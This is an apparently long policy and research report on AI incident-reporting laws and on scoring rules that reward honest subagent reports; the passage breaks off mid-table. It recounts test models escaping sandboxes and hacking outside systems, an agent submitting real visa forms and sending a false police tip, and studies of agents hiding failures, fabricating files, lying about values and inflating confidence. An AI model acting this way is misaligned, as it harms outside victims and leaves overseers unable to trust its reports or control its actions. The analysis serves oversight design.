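Employees have biases too. Some exaggerate because of a grudge or a sincere fear that most experts don't share, so a regulator shouldn't treat an accusation as proof, but it can use one to decide where to send auditors. Suppose 5% of developers are hiding something, and employees send tips about 46% of those developers and 5% of the honest ones. Auditors who chose a developer at random would have a one in 20 chance of picking one that is hiding something, while auditors who followed a tip would have about a one in three chance. A tip that includes internal documents is more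 reliable, because documents are harder to fake than an accusation.

### Trust but verify

California combines these sources by letting developers write their own safety rules and report on their own risks, while giving the government some power to check. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. That report also called risk assessments by outsiders "essential", according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

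In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting the idea into practice. It starts from a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that early rules may be wrong, but waiting for certainty could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence that later laws can use. The law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

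Trusting companies' reports first makes sense only if later checks are good enough to deter false ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs more capable evaluators and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also expect the early choice of how much detail to put in companies' safety frameworks to shape how the law works for years. That choice affects honesty as well as safety, because vague promises are hard to check.

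The state must also decide which claims to check. Suppose a developer makes 100 checkable claims and inspectors pick ten at random. If ten of the claims are false, the inspectors have a 67% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, they have a 10% chance of finding it, and a developer hiding a single dangerous result needs only one false claim. Random checks are therefore good for catching habitual carelessness, but inspectors should always examine the few claims on which a release depends.

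A state that wants independent verifiers has to recruit them from a small group of experts whom AI developers also want to hire. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the Carnegie guide, has since moved to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide and has argued for private governance of AI, has moved to OpenAI. Michael Chen, another co-writer, now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. These moves don't show that anyone slanted the guide's advice.

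## Getting developers to report their own incidents

Inspectors can only check claims that someone has made. If an AI agent breaks out of a test and gets into another company's computers, the victim may notice the break-in without knowing whose agent did it. The developer may be the only one who can trace the break-in to the agent. A regulator that wants to learn of such incidents has to make reporting them in the developer's interest.

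### When it pays to own up

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models how a regulator could get offenders to report themselves. An offender can confess and pay a fixed penalty, or stay silent and risk a larger one. If the larger penalty is $50 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs $10 million on average. The offender will therefore confess if the penalty for confessing is slightly below $10 million.

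This leniency doesn't make offending more attractive, because a company deciding how careful to be expects to lose about $10 million per offence whether it plans to confess or stay silent. But the regulator no longer has to investigate offenders who confess, and companies that dislike risk prefer a certain penalty to a chance of a larger one.

An AI developer that reports an incident also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. With this cost of exposure added to Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a developer reports if

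penalty after reporting + cost of exposure < chance of discovery × total loss if discovered.

Suppose the bad publicity from reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million, and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. Even if the regulator doesn't fine reported incidents, the developer will stay silent unless discovery would cost it more than $25 million. That total includes both the fine and the bad publicity from discovery. If the publicity costs the same $5 million, the fine has to exceed $20 million. If customers mind a cover-up much more than an accident, and the publicity costs $15 million, a fine above $10 million is enough.

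SB 53's cap on fines is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Neither amount would be enough in this example, as these figures show (in millions of dollars, with no penalty after reporting and $5 million of bad publicity after discovery):

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Does the developer report? |
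|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 1, 20% chance of discovery | 5 | 1.2 | No |
| Fine of 10, 20% chance of discovery | 5 | 3 | No |
| Fine of 1, 90% chance of discovery | 5 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Fine of 1, 20% chance of discovery, confidential report | 1 | 1.2 | Yes |

Here, confidentiality gets the developer to report, but a tenfold increase in the fine does not. A developer that stays silent has only a 20% chance of paying the fine, while one that reports is certain to bear the cost of exposure. Reducing that cost by $1 therefore encourages reporting as much as raising the fine by $5.

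### What the laws count as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
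- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last kind can occur without harm. According to the State Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

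According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, and use essentially the same definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to its AI Office. The rules differ more in their deadlines and penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
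|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Without undue delay |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

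Only the EU's fine is large enough to give a leading developer much reason to report its own incidents. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $600 million. With a 20% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be about $120 million, far more than the $5 million cost of exposure in the example.

Another gap in California's fine is that it exempts smaller developers. SB 53 requires every frontier developer (anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) to report incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined under the law for failing to report.

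The law also requires little information. A report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement" and indicate whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet these requirements without explaining what caused the incident. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

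California does more to protect developers from the publicity a report could bring. Incident reports there are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals. Officials may still pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, so a developer can't count on complete secrecy. Some of the information Illinois receives is also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the state's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

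SB 53 doesn't offer leniency to developers that report their own incidents. If an incident happened because a developer ignored its published safety framework, that is a separate violation with a fine of up to $1 million, and an honest report could give the state the evidence to impose it. The developer could then be fined as much for the violation it revealed as it would have risked by hiding the incident.

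Other provisions make it riskier for developers to conceal incidents. Members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and employees may disclose them too. Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and an auditor might find an incident that the company has not reported.

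### The breach of Hugging Face

Several incidents in 2026 tested these definitions. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said the breach didn't meet the threshold for a report.

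This decision is understandable given the text of the law. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the incident could only have qualified under the category for deceptive models. The models did get past OpenAI's controls, but the state would also have had to find that they did so by deceiving OpenAI and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, so the shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois wouldn't have made a difference.

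OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway, published a technical report and let outsiders investigate. Hugging Face was an identifiable victim with its own records of the attack, so OpenAI may have expected the breach to become public even if it stayed silent. A developer loses little by reporting first when discovery is almost certain. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a developer would report voluntarily if its agent left no victim, or if the victim never noticed.

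It is similarly hard to draw conclusions from all the known incidents, because nobody knows how many others the developers have kept quiet about or failed to notice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public has learned of the known ones through independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that were hacked and the developers themselves.

OpenAI later asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models that are still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. That change would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would also make rivals disclose the kind of breach that OpenAI had already disclosed. If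 every developer had to report such breaches, each report would probably do less damage to the company that made it.

The EU's rules are also unclear about whether a breach like this one must be reported. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta explain that OpenAI may not have had to report it, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but that guidance isn't binding.

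Other developers will notice how the AI Office treats a company that reports an incident. If an investigation costs $10 million in lawyers and staff time, and a company can avoid it by deciding that a borderline incident doesn't qualify, the investigation works like a $10 million penalty for reporting. But a regulator that accepted any report without question would soon receive reports with very little detail. It could reduce both problems by making clear that it investigates incomplete reports, and by investigating unreported incidents at least as thoroughly as reported ones.

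### Reports that came late

In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

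OpenAI apologised for the delay in Australia and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A company has good reason to wait, since an early report may be wrong. But waiting also lets it decide how to present the story, and leaves the victim unable to protect itself in the meantime.

The wording of a deadline can encourage this kind of delay. New York gives developers 72 hours from "a determination" that a critical safety incident occurred, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If a developer controls when it makes that determination, it can investigate for a month before the 72 hours begin. In Illinois, the reporting period begins once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, which is harder to put off. California and New York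 also let developers amend their reports, so a developer can report early without having every fact right.

A deadline of this kind would have done little about the delays at Anthropic. In October 2026 the company disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications to the US State Department. The model's task was to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted that instead, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model hadn't compromised its systems.

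Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew what its model had done. Under a law that measures delay from discovery, only the days between Anthropic detecting the tip and telling the police would have counted.

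Counting a reporting deadline from discovery can even give a developer a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose a developer must report every incident it finds, and each report exposes it to $5 million in costs. If it doesn't monitor its models, outsiders discover 20% of the incidents, and each of those also costs it $5 million, so the average is $1 million per incident. It owes no fine for failing to report incidents it didn't know about. Monitoring therefore costs it an extra $4 million for each incident it finds, and raising the fine for silence doesn't change this.

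Monitoring also has benefits, because a developer that finds out what went wrong can prevent the next incident. But a regulator that relies on reports should also require developers to look for incidents and keep the records that would reveal them. GovAI proposes that the law specify what data developers must preserve. It also wants a more reliable way to trace an AI agent to its developer, which would help victims work out who was responsible. In the self-reporting example, if better tracing raised the chance of discovery from 20% to 60%, the loss needed to get a developer to report would fall from $25 million to $8.3 million.

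Both of Anthropic's incidents fell far below the states' threshold. OpenAI's proposed amendment probably wouldn't have covered them either, because the models used public forms and didn't have to get past any security. But the incidents still help show whether a developer can keep a model within the limits of its task, so a definition based on injuries and stolen data omits some of the information a regulator would most want.

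### Washington demands reports, then offers leniency

When these incidents became public, no federal law required developers to report them. As Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, existing duties apply only to certain kinds of harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misleads people about its products' safety. But a developer may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it sees in a test if that behaviour has caused no breach or other harm.

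Hacking law doesn't fill the gap, because the main federal statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission. When an agent acts on its own, prosecutors may struggle to identify anyone who meant it to break in. The White House's unpublished August framework had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

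The administration took a harder line after Anthropic's disclosure. On October 9 its task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). But its statement named no penalty for failing to comply. In the self-reporting formula, a demand without a penalty changes a developer's decision only if the developer fears informal punishment by the government, such as withheld contracts.

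In the same month, the administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent incidents, but it can also make the developer less willing to describe them. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which are the facts a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to establish, as Hoefer observes.

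The task force seems to have recognised this conflict by November. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for at least the next 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials reportedly worried that the agencies' existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. Emergent is a software company with a news page, and its account relies on one unnamed official, so the November advice is much less certain than the October demand.

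If the account is right, the offer leaves open details that its value depends on. A developer that reports in the eleventh month needs to know whether its report will stay protected or lose protection a month later. Advice to agencies is also easier to reverse than a law, and regulators have previously used honest answers against the people who gave them. Federal agencies can't make promises for state attorneys general, the EU or private plaintiffs, who may worry a developer more than a federal regulator does.

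An offer of leniency is also valuable only to a developer that expects a penalty, and one with no federal duty to report may expect none. Most of the harm it suffers by reporting an incident comes from exposure. A regulator can reduce that harm by keeping the report confidential, but waiving a fine won't remove it.

### Incidents that almost happened

A week after the October demand, three federal agencies responsible for technical standards, intelligence and cybersecurity (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten practices for handling incidents and uses the administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". It also defines two kinds of event that developers should watch for.

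A *control incident* occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits, explicit or implicit, may define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. It doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the agent was following somebody's instructions.

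A *control near-miss* is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. For example, an agent might find a way out of its test environment but trigger an alarm before using it.

These definitions fit the events of 2026 much better than the states' laws do. The Hugging Face breach would count as a control incident, and the visa applications most likely would too. The agencies also list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example, which describes the false police tip. But the practices are voluntary, even though the task force had just described disclosure as an obligation. The definition also depends on the word "significant", and the agencies have left severity scoring for future work. Until they settle how to score severity, a developer can keep an embarrassing event out of the count by deciding it was minor.

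GovAI would go further and require developers to report near misses. It also wants the law to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. One reason to include near misses is that they are more common than incidents, so they show sooner whether a developer's controls are getting worse. Suppose a developer normally has two incidents and 100 near misses a year, and both rise by half. Three incidents would be weak evidence that its controls had got worse, because a developer whose controls hadn't changed would have three or more in about one year in three. A rise from 100 near misses to 150 would almost never happen by chance.

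Incident counts are easy to misread because they depend on how hard a developer looks for incidents. A careful developer that has 40 near misses and notices 90% of them will report 36, while a careless one that has 100 and notices 20% will report only 20. A regulator that treated more reports as a sign of danger would punish the careful developer and encourage others to look less hard.

A mandatory rule would also be hard to enforce. A near miss inside a company has no victim, so outsiders might discover only one in 100. Even if reporting a near miss costs $100,000 in staff time and embarrassment, a developer will stay silent unless discovery would cost it more than $10 million. Inspecting companies' logs would raise the chance of discovery. Without inspections, a regulator will hear about near misses mainly from developers that don't expect reporting to hurt them.

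### Aviation's approach

The best-known example of people reporting their own mistakes is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of errors and near misses from pilots and other aviation workers in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates these workers, has NASA run the system because NASA has no power to punish them. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. They say NASA's role helped build trust, as did its ability to guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability.

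Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine industries, including nuclear power, medicine and railways. They found that few systems are used both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two purposes require different designs. People won't volunteer information to an agency that may fine them for it. A regulator may also not want the reports if a large number of incidents would make it look bad. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

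Aviation has a *safe harbour*, a promise to spare people some penalties if they report under stated conditions. The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences over an inadvertent violation, such as misreading an instruction and flying at the wrong altitude, if they report it within ten days. The promise excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents.

Aviation's approach to incident reporting only partly transfers to AI. Anonymity works in aviation because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a useful description of an incident would often reveal which one was involved. Pilots also report as individuals, mainly to protect their licences, whereas a company has to consider how customers, investors and rivals will react, and none of these groups has promised leniency.

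Even so, the US government could copy the separation of roles. An agency that can't fine developers could collect reports of near misses, and a different one could enforce the duty to report serious incidents. The present arrangement partly resembles this, since the voluntary practices invite developers to share what they learn with NIST, NSA and CISA, none of which regulates AI. But the official designing the task force's reporting process, Emil Michael, works for the Pentagon, and developers may be less candid with a department that also awards large contracts.

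Aviation also keeps investigation separate from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory authority, which Wei and Heim say has made companies more willing to take part. GovAI proposes independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. It considers the voluntary investigation of the Hugging Face breach useful but too limited, because it left important questions unanswered. The EU's rules don't require outside investigations or routine sharing of lessons between companies.

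### Does leniency protect careless developers?

Under a safe harbour, a developer could neglect its controls, let an agent do damage, and then escape punishment by reporting the incident. Whether this happens depends on how much leniency the regulator offers.

Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of an incident this year, which it can prevent by spending $4 million on better controls. If a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the developer $50 million, then hiding an incident costs $10 million on average. Without the controls, the developer would lose an average of $5 million this year, so it buys them.

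Now suppose the regulator forgives every incident that a developer reports. Reporting then costs only the $5 million of exposure, so the average cost of going without the controls falls to $2.5 million, and the developer no longer buys them. The objection is correct in this case. But if the regulator charges $4 million for a reported incident, reporting costs $9 million, less than the $10 million for not reporting. The developer will report any incident, and will also buy the controls, because going without them costs $4.5 million on average. Any charge between $3 million and $5 million would have both effects.

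A regulator would need to know a lot about a company to pick a charge in such a narrow range. It could instead limit leniency to certain kinds of conduct, as the FAA does. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such terms to polluters since 1995. It can waive the punitive part of a fine for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations, but it can still recover the money they saved by breaking the law. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious harm don't qualify. A company gets the full reduction only if it found the violation through systematic checks of its own operations, and a smaller one if it found the violation by chance. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to monitor their models.

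Evidence from this programme suggests that leniency supplements enforcement but doesn't replace it. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced certain enforcement measures. Immunity from prosecution also made disclosure more likely. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance. Leniency may not have caused the improvement, since companies that were already improving may have been more willing to disclose violations.

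By inference, these results also count against offering AI developers leniency on its own. The EPA could forgive part of a large fine because it had the power to inspect factories and impose one, whereas an American AI regulator has hardly anything to forgive. Waiving SB 53's $1 million fine would protect few careless developers and persuade few to come forward, because the fine deters so little carelessness to begin with.

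GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours before adopting them widely, and requiring developers to plan how to fix what went wrong and show that they have done so. Near misses from internal tests would be a sensible place to start. They have no victims to compensate, and a regulator would otherwise hear about few of them, so it would lose little by forgiving them. For incidents that harm outsiders, a safe harbour could reduce the regulator's fine but leave victims free to sue. This would still give developers some reason to be careful, but also a reason not to report.

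## AI subagents reporting to an orchestrator

Like a developer after an incident, a subagent that fails at its task can admit the failure or present the work as a success. An orchestrator can check far more of the reports it receives than a regulator can. But checking takes time and computing power, and an orchestrator that repeated all of its subagents' work would gain little by delegating it.

### Error, overconfidence and strategy

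Suppose a subagent reports a 90% chance that its code works, and the code fails. The subagent may have been honest but unlucky, since code with a 90% chance of working fails one time in ten. If its code works only 60% of the time when it reports 90%, it is poorly calibrated, and an orchestrator that keeps records can learn to read 90% as 60%. But a subagent may believe the chance is 60% and report 90% because the orchestrator uses the most confident answer. This is strategic misreporting, and a correction based on past records will fail when the stakes change, because the size of the exaggeration depends on what the subagent gains by it.

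Poor self-knowledge can look like dishonesty. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what language models said they would do in a described situation with what they did. The correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behaviour, with an average bias of −0.19. Asking about AI assistants in general, instead of the model itself, removed most of the understatement, so part of it seems to come from reluctance to give an incriminating answer. But the correlation rose only to 0.16. Better incentives might overcome the reluctance, but they can't give a model self-knowledge it lacks.

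### What training does to admissions of failure

Developers often train models by rewarding correct results. An admission of failure appears only in a failed attempt, so training that discourages everything the model wrote in that attempt also discourages the admission.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested whether small language models that had learned to admit failure would keep doing so after further training that rewarded only correct answers. The models had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target from four given numbers. The researchers repeated the further training 20 times with the main model. Across these runs, the share of problems it solved ranged from 34% to 49%, but the share of failures it admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. It falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of its failures and did not mention the remaining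 ones.

After this training, the model admitted 63% of its failures on average, down from 68%, though half of the 20 versions admitted more than before. Rewarding only results therefore didn't consistently teach the model to hide failures, but how often it admitted them depended largely on chance. In another test, the admission rate varied from 19% to 85% when the only change was how the computer grouped and rounded its calculations.

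Harmless habits were just as unstable. When the researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to say it, later versions used the phrase between 0% and 90% of the time. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 versions still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. A clear rule about when to report failure might make those reports more stable too. Feng and colleagues also made admissions much more consistent by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts, though the small models then solved fewer problems.

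An orchestrator can't assume that a new version of a subagent will be as candid as the last one, even if both score the same on tasks, so each version has to build its own reputation for honest reporting.

### Broken tools and false values

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 11 language models with 200 tasks they couldn't complete as instructed. Nobody told the agents to lie. When the tool for reading files didn't work, an agent using GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem 27.5% of the time, and one using Kimi-K2 97.5% of the time. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the expected name and analysed it as if it were real. Instructions meant to prevent this helped only a little.

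These models date from 2025, but Smyth and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models in their file reviews. Guo and colleagues also found that strict output formats made concealment more common. An agent that can answer only A, B, C or D has nowhere to write that it couldn't open the file, so an orchestrator should always give agents a way to report failure.

An agent that doesn't report a broken tool may have lost track of what happened, but this is less likely in *DecepEval* (2026), where agents received explicit notice of the problem during the task. In one case, an aviation safety agent cited an authorisation without disclosing that it was no longer valid, because citing it brought an immediate benefit. The researchers added pressure to the tasks, such as a warning that an honest report would lower the agent's evaluation, so the cases show how agents respond to a bad incentive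 rather than how often they misreport without one.

The instructions mattered even more in an experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Two simulated drones explored a grid whose squares were each worth between −1 and 2 points. Only the first drone could see the values, and it reported them to the second. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second. In eight trials of four rounds each, the first drone misreported 72 of 128 values (56%), with the share ranging from 37.5% to 75% across trials.

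The paper sets out one trial in full. In the last round, the first drone reported a square worth 2 as worth −1, and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone took the square worth 1 and left the square worth 2 to the first. The team scored 3 points, the maximum for that round, and it also earned the maximum in the other three rounds. The lies moved points from one drone to the other without lowering the team's score, and the instructions rewarded this. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents lie without being given a reason, but it clearly shows the risk of adding a private goal to a shared one. An instruction to report values accurately, ranked above both scores, would have removed the conflict.

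### Who speaks and what they report

Honest subagents help only if the orchestrator acts on their reports. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 1,890 tasks with 16 agent systems. Each orchestrator had four subagents. One had a risky goal, such as carrying out a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, and the other three served the user. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72% of cases on average.

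Labels influenced whom the orchestrator asked. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels correctly showed which subagents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when they showed the reverse. Some of this increase may have another cause, since the models behind the labels also changed in the examples that Mao and colleagues describe.

Asking every subagent didn't solve the problem. When one subagent recommended a dangerous action, a safer answer was available in 84% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25%. When all four subagents had answered, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if a correction came before the first action and in 56.5% if it came afterwards.

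In a test with one orchestrator model, hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measures, though final harm rose slightly in two of the three software setups. Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm in all three, perhaps because a genuine label made the orchestrator trust a risky subagent more. An orchestrator should therefore judge answers before seeing which model wrote them and before letting any subagent change files.

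### Giving the task to the highest claim

An orchestrator that ignores labels still needs a way to choose between subagents, and one obvious way is to compare their stated confidence. Suppose one agent has a 60% chance of completing a task and another has a 70% chance. The orchestrator gives the task to whichever claims the higher chance, and being chosen is worth 1 point to an agent. If the second agent is honest, the first can get the task by claiming slightly more than 70%, which lowers the chance of success from 70% to 60%.

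The orchestrator could test both agents' work and score their claims with the Brier score. Overstating by 0.1 then lowers the first agent's expected reward by only 0.01 times the weight of the score. The weight would have to be at least 100 points to stop the agent from gaining by this exaggeration. If the two chances were 69% and 70%, it would have to be 10,000. Zhou and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever the weight, some agents will be close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating.

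Changing what the winner earns works better. Suppose the first agent has a 0.6 chance of success and the second has a 0.7 chance. The chosen agent receives 1 point if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, loses points equal to the chance its rival claimed in either case, and gets no other benefit from being chosen. If both agents tell the truth, the second wins and earns an average of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points. If the first agent exaggerates to win, it earns an average of 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 points.

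An agent's claim determines whether it wins but not how much it pays. Winning therefore benefits it exactly when its chance of success is higher than its rival's claim, and an honest claim makes it win in just those cases, whatever the rival does. Bidders tell the truth for the same reason in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

This rule has two weaknesses. The second agent could claim 95% instead of 70% and earn the same amount, so the orchestrator may learn which agent is better without learning its true chance. If being chosen still brings a separate benefit of 1 point, the first agent gains 0.9 points by exaggerating.

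### Audited Pivot Scoring

Zhou and colleagues' mechanism, Audited Pivot Scoring, addresses both weaknesses. It subtracts the separate benefit of being chosen and adds a Brier score. With one task to assign, an agent's payoff is then

if chosen: result − highest rival claim + w × score

if not chosen: w × score

where the result is 1 or 0, w is the weight of the score, and the score is 1 minus the squared error of the agent's claim. When the orchestrator chooses several agents, each pays for the reported value that the others lose because it took part. This is the *pivot* charge. Even a small weight is now enough, because the score only has to stop an agent from misstating its chance when the misstatement wouldn't change who gets the task.

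Testing every answer would take a lot of resources, so the orchestrator audits a random sample and scales up the rewards that depend on the outcome. If it audits one answer in ten, it multiplies these rewards by ten. The average payoff stays the same, but individual payoffs vary much more. Leaving the score aside, an agent chosen over a rival that claimed 60% loses 0.6 points if it isn't audited and gains 9.4 if it is audited and succeeded. At this audit rate, the variance of the payoffs was 15 times as high as with full auditing in one of the researchers' settings and 30 times in another.

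In the first experiment, agents inflated their confidence by 0.218 when only selection mattered. Adding a Brier score reduced the inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still exaggerated enough to cross the selection cutoff. In a second experiment, agents could use a tool that showed the expected payoff from each possible claim.

| Rule | Average distance between claim and belief | Agents crossing the cutoff | Rounds that chose the same agents as honest claims would |
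|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Brier score, benefit of being chosen removed | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

More agents crossed the cutoff under the plain Brier score when they had the tool, which suggests that a flawed rule gets worse as agents get better at calculating. Most of the improvement came from removing the benefit of being chosen. The simpler rule that did only this chose the right agents more often than Audited Pivot Scoring did.

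The pivot charge helps when agents miscalculate, because it increases the penalty for mistakes that change the selection. In simulations that added random errors to the agents' payoff estimates, it cut such mistakes from 18.6% to 11.2%. But the second experiment tested only whether agents would choose well from a list of payoffs, not whether they could work out for themselves that honesty is in their interest. The theory also doesn't cover agents that collude.

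### Agents that score one another

Audits need an outcome that someone can check. When nobody can tell whether an answer is right, an orchestrator can still compare it with other agents' answers. In *peer prediction*, an agent gets a higher reward if its answer helps predict another agent's answer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a separate language model, which they call the expert, to make the predictions. The first agent's score is

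ln(probability of the second agent's answer after reading the first's ÷ probability before).

If the expert gives the second agent's answer a 50% chance before seeing the first agent's answer and 80% after, the first agent scores 0.47. If the probability instead falls to 20%, the first agent scores −0.92. The expert only has to judge which answers tend to occur together, not which are right. Independent agents are more likely to agree on the truth than on the same falsehood.

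To test this, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores, using an expert about a sixtieth of its size. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using direct grades from a judge model nearly the same size as the trained model. In a separate test, judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer scores remained useful when the size ratio was over 100.

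Qiu and colleagues proved that when the other agents are honest, honesty is an agent's best choice if they all share the same starting beliefs, and approximately the best choice if their beliefs differ but the group is large and varied. The proof only covers an agent that lies alone, and agents that are copies of one model may all lie together.

A software inspection, adapted from an example by Bergemann and colleagues, illustrates the danger. Two agents inspect a program that is equally likely to be safe or flawed. If it is safe, neither finds anything, and if it is flawed, exactly one of them finds the flaw. Both agents want the orchestrator to approve the program, but the orchestrator wants to approve it only if it is safe.

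An agent that found a flaw knows that the other found nothing. An agent that found nothing believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other found nothing either. The orchestrator treats each report as a forecast of the other agent's report and scores it with a version of the Brier score:

| What the agent found | Average score for the truth | Average score for a lie |
|---|---|---|
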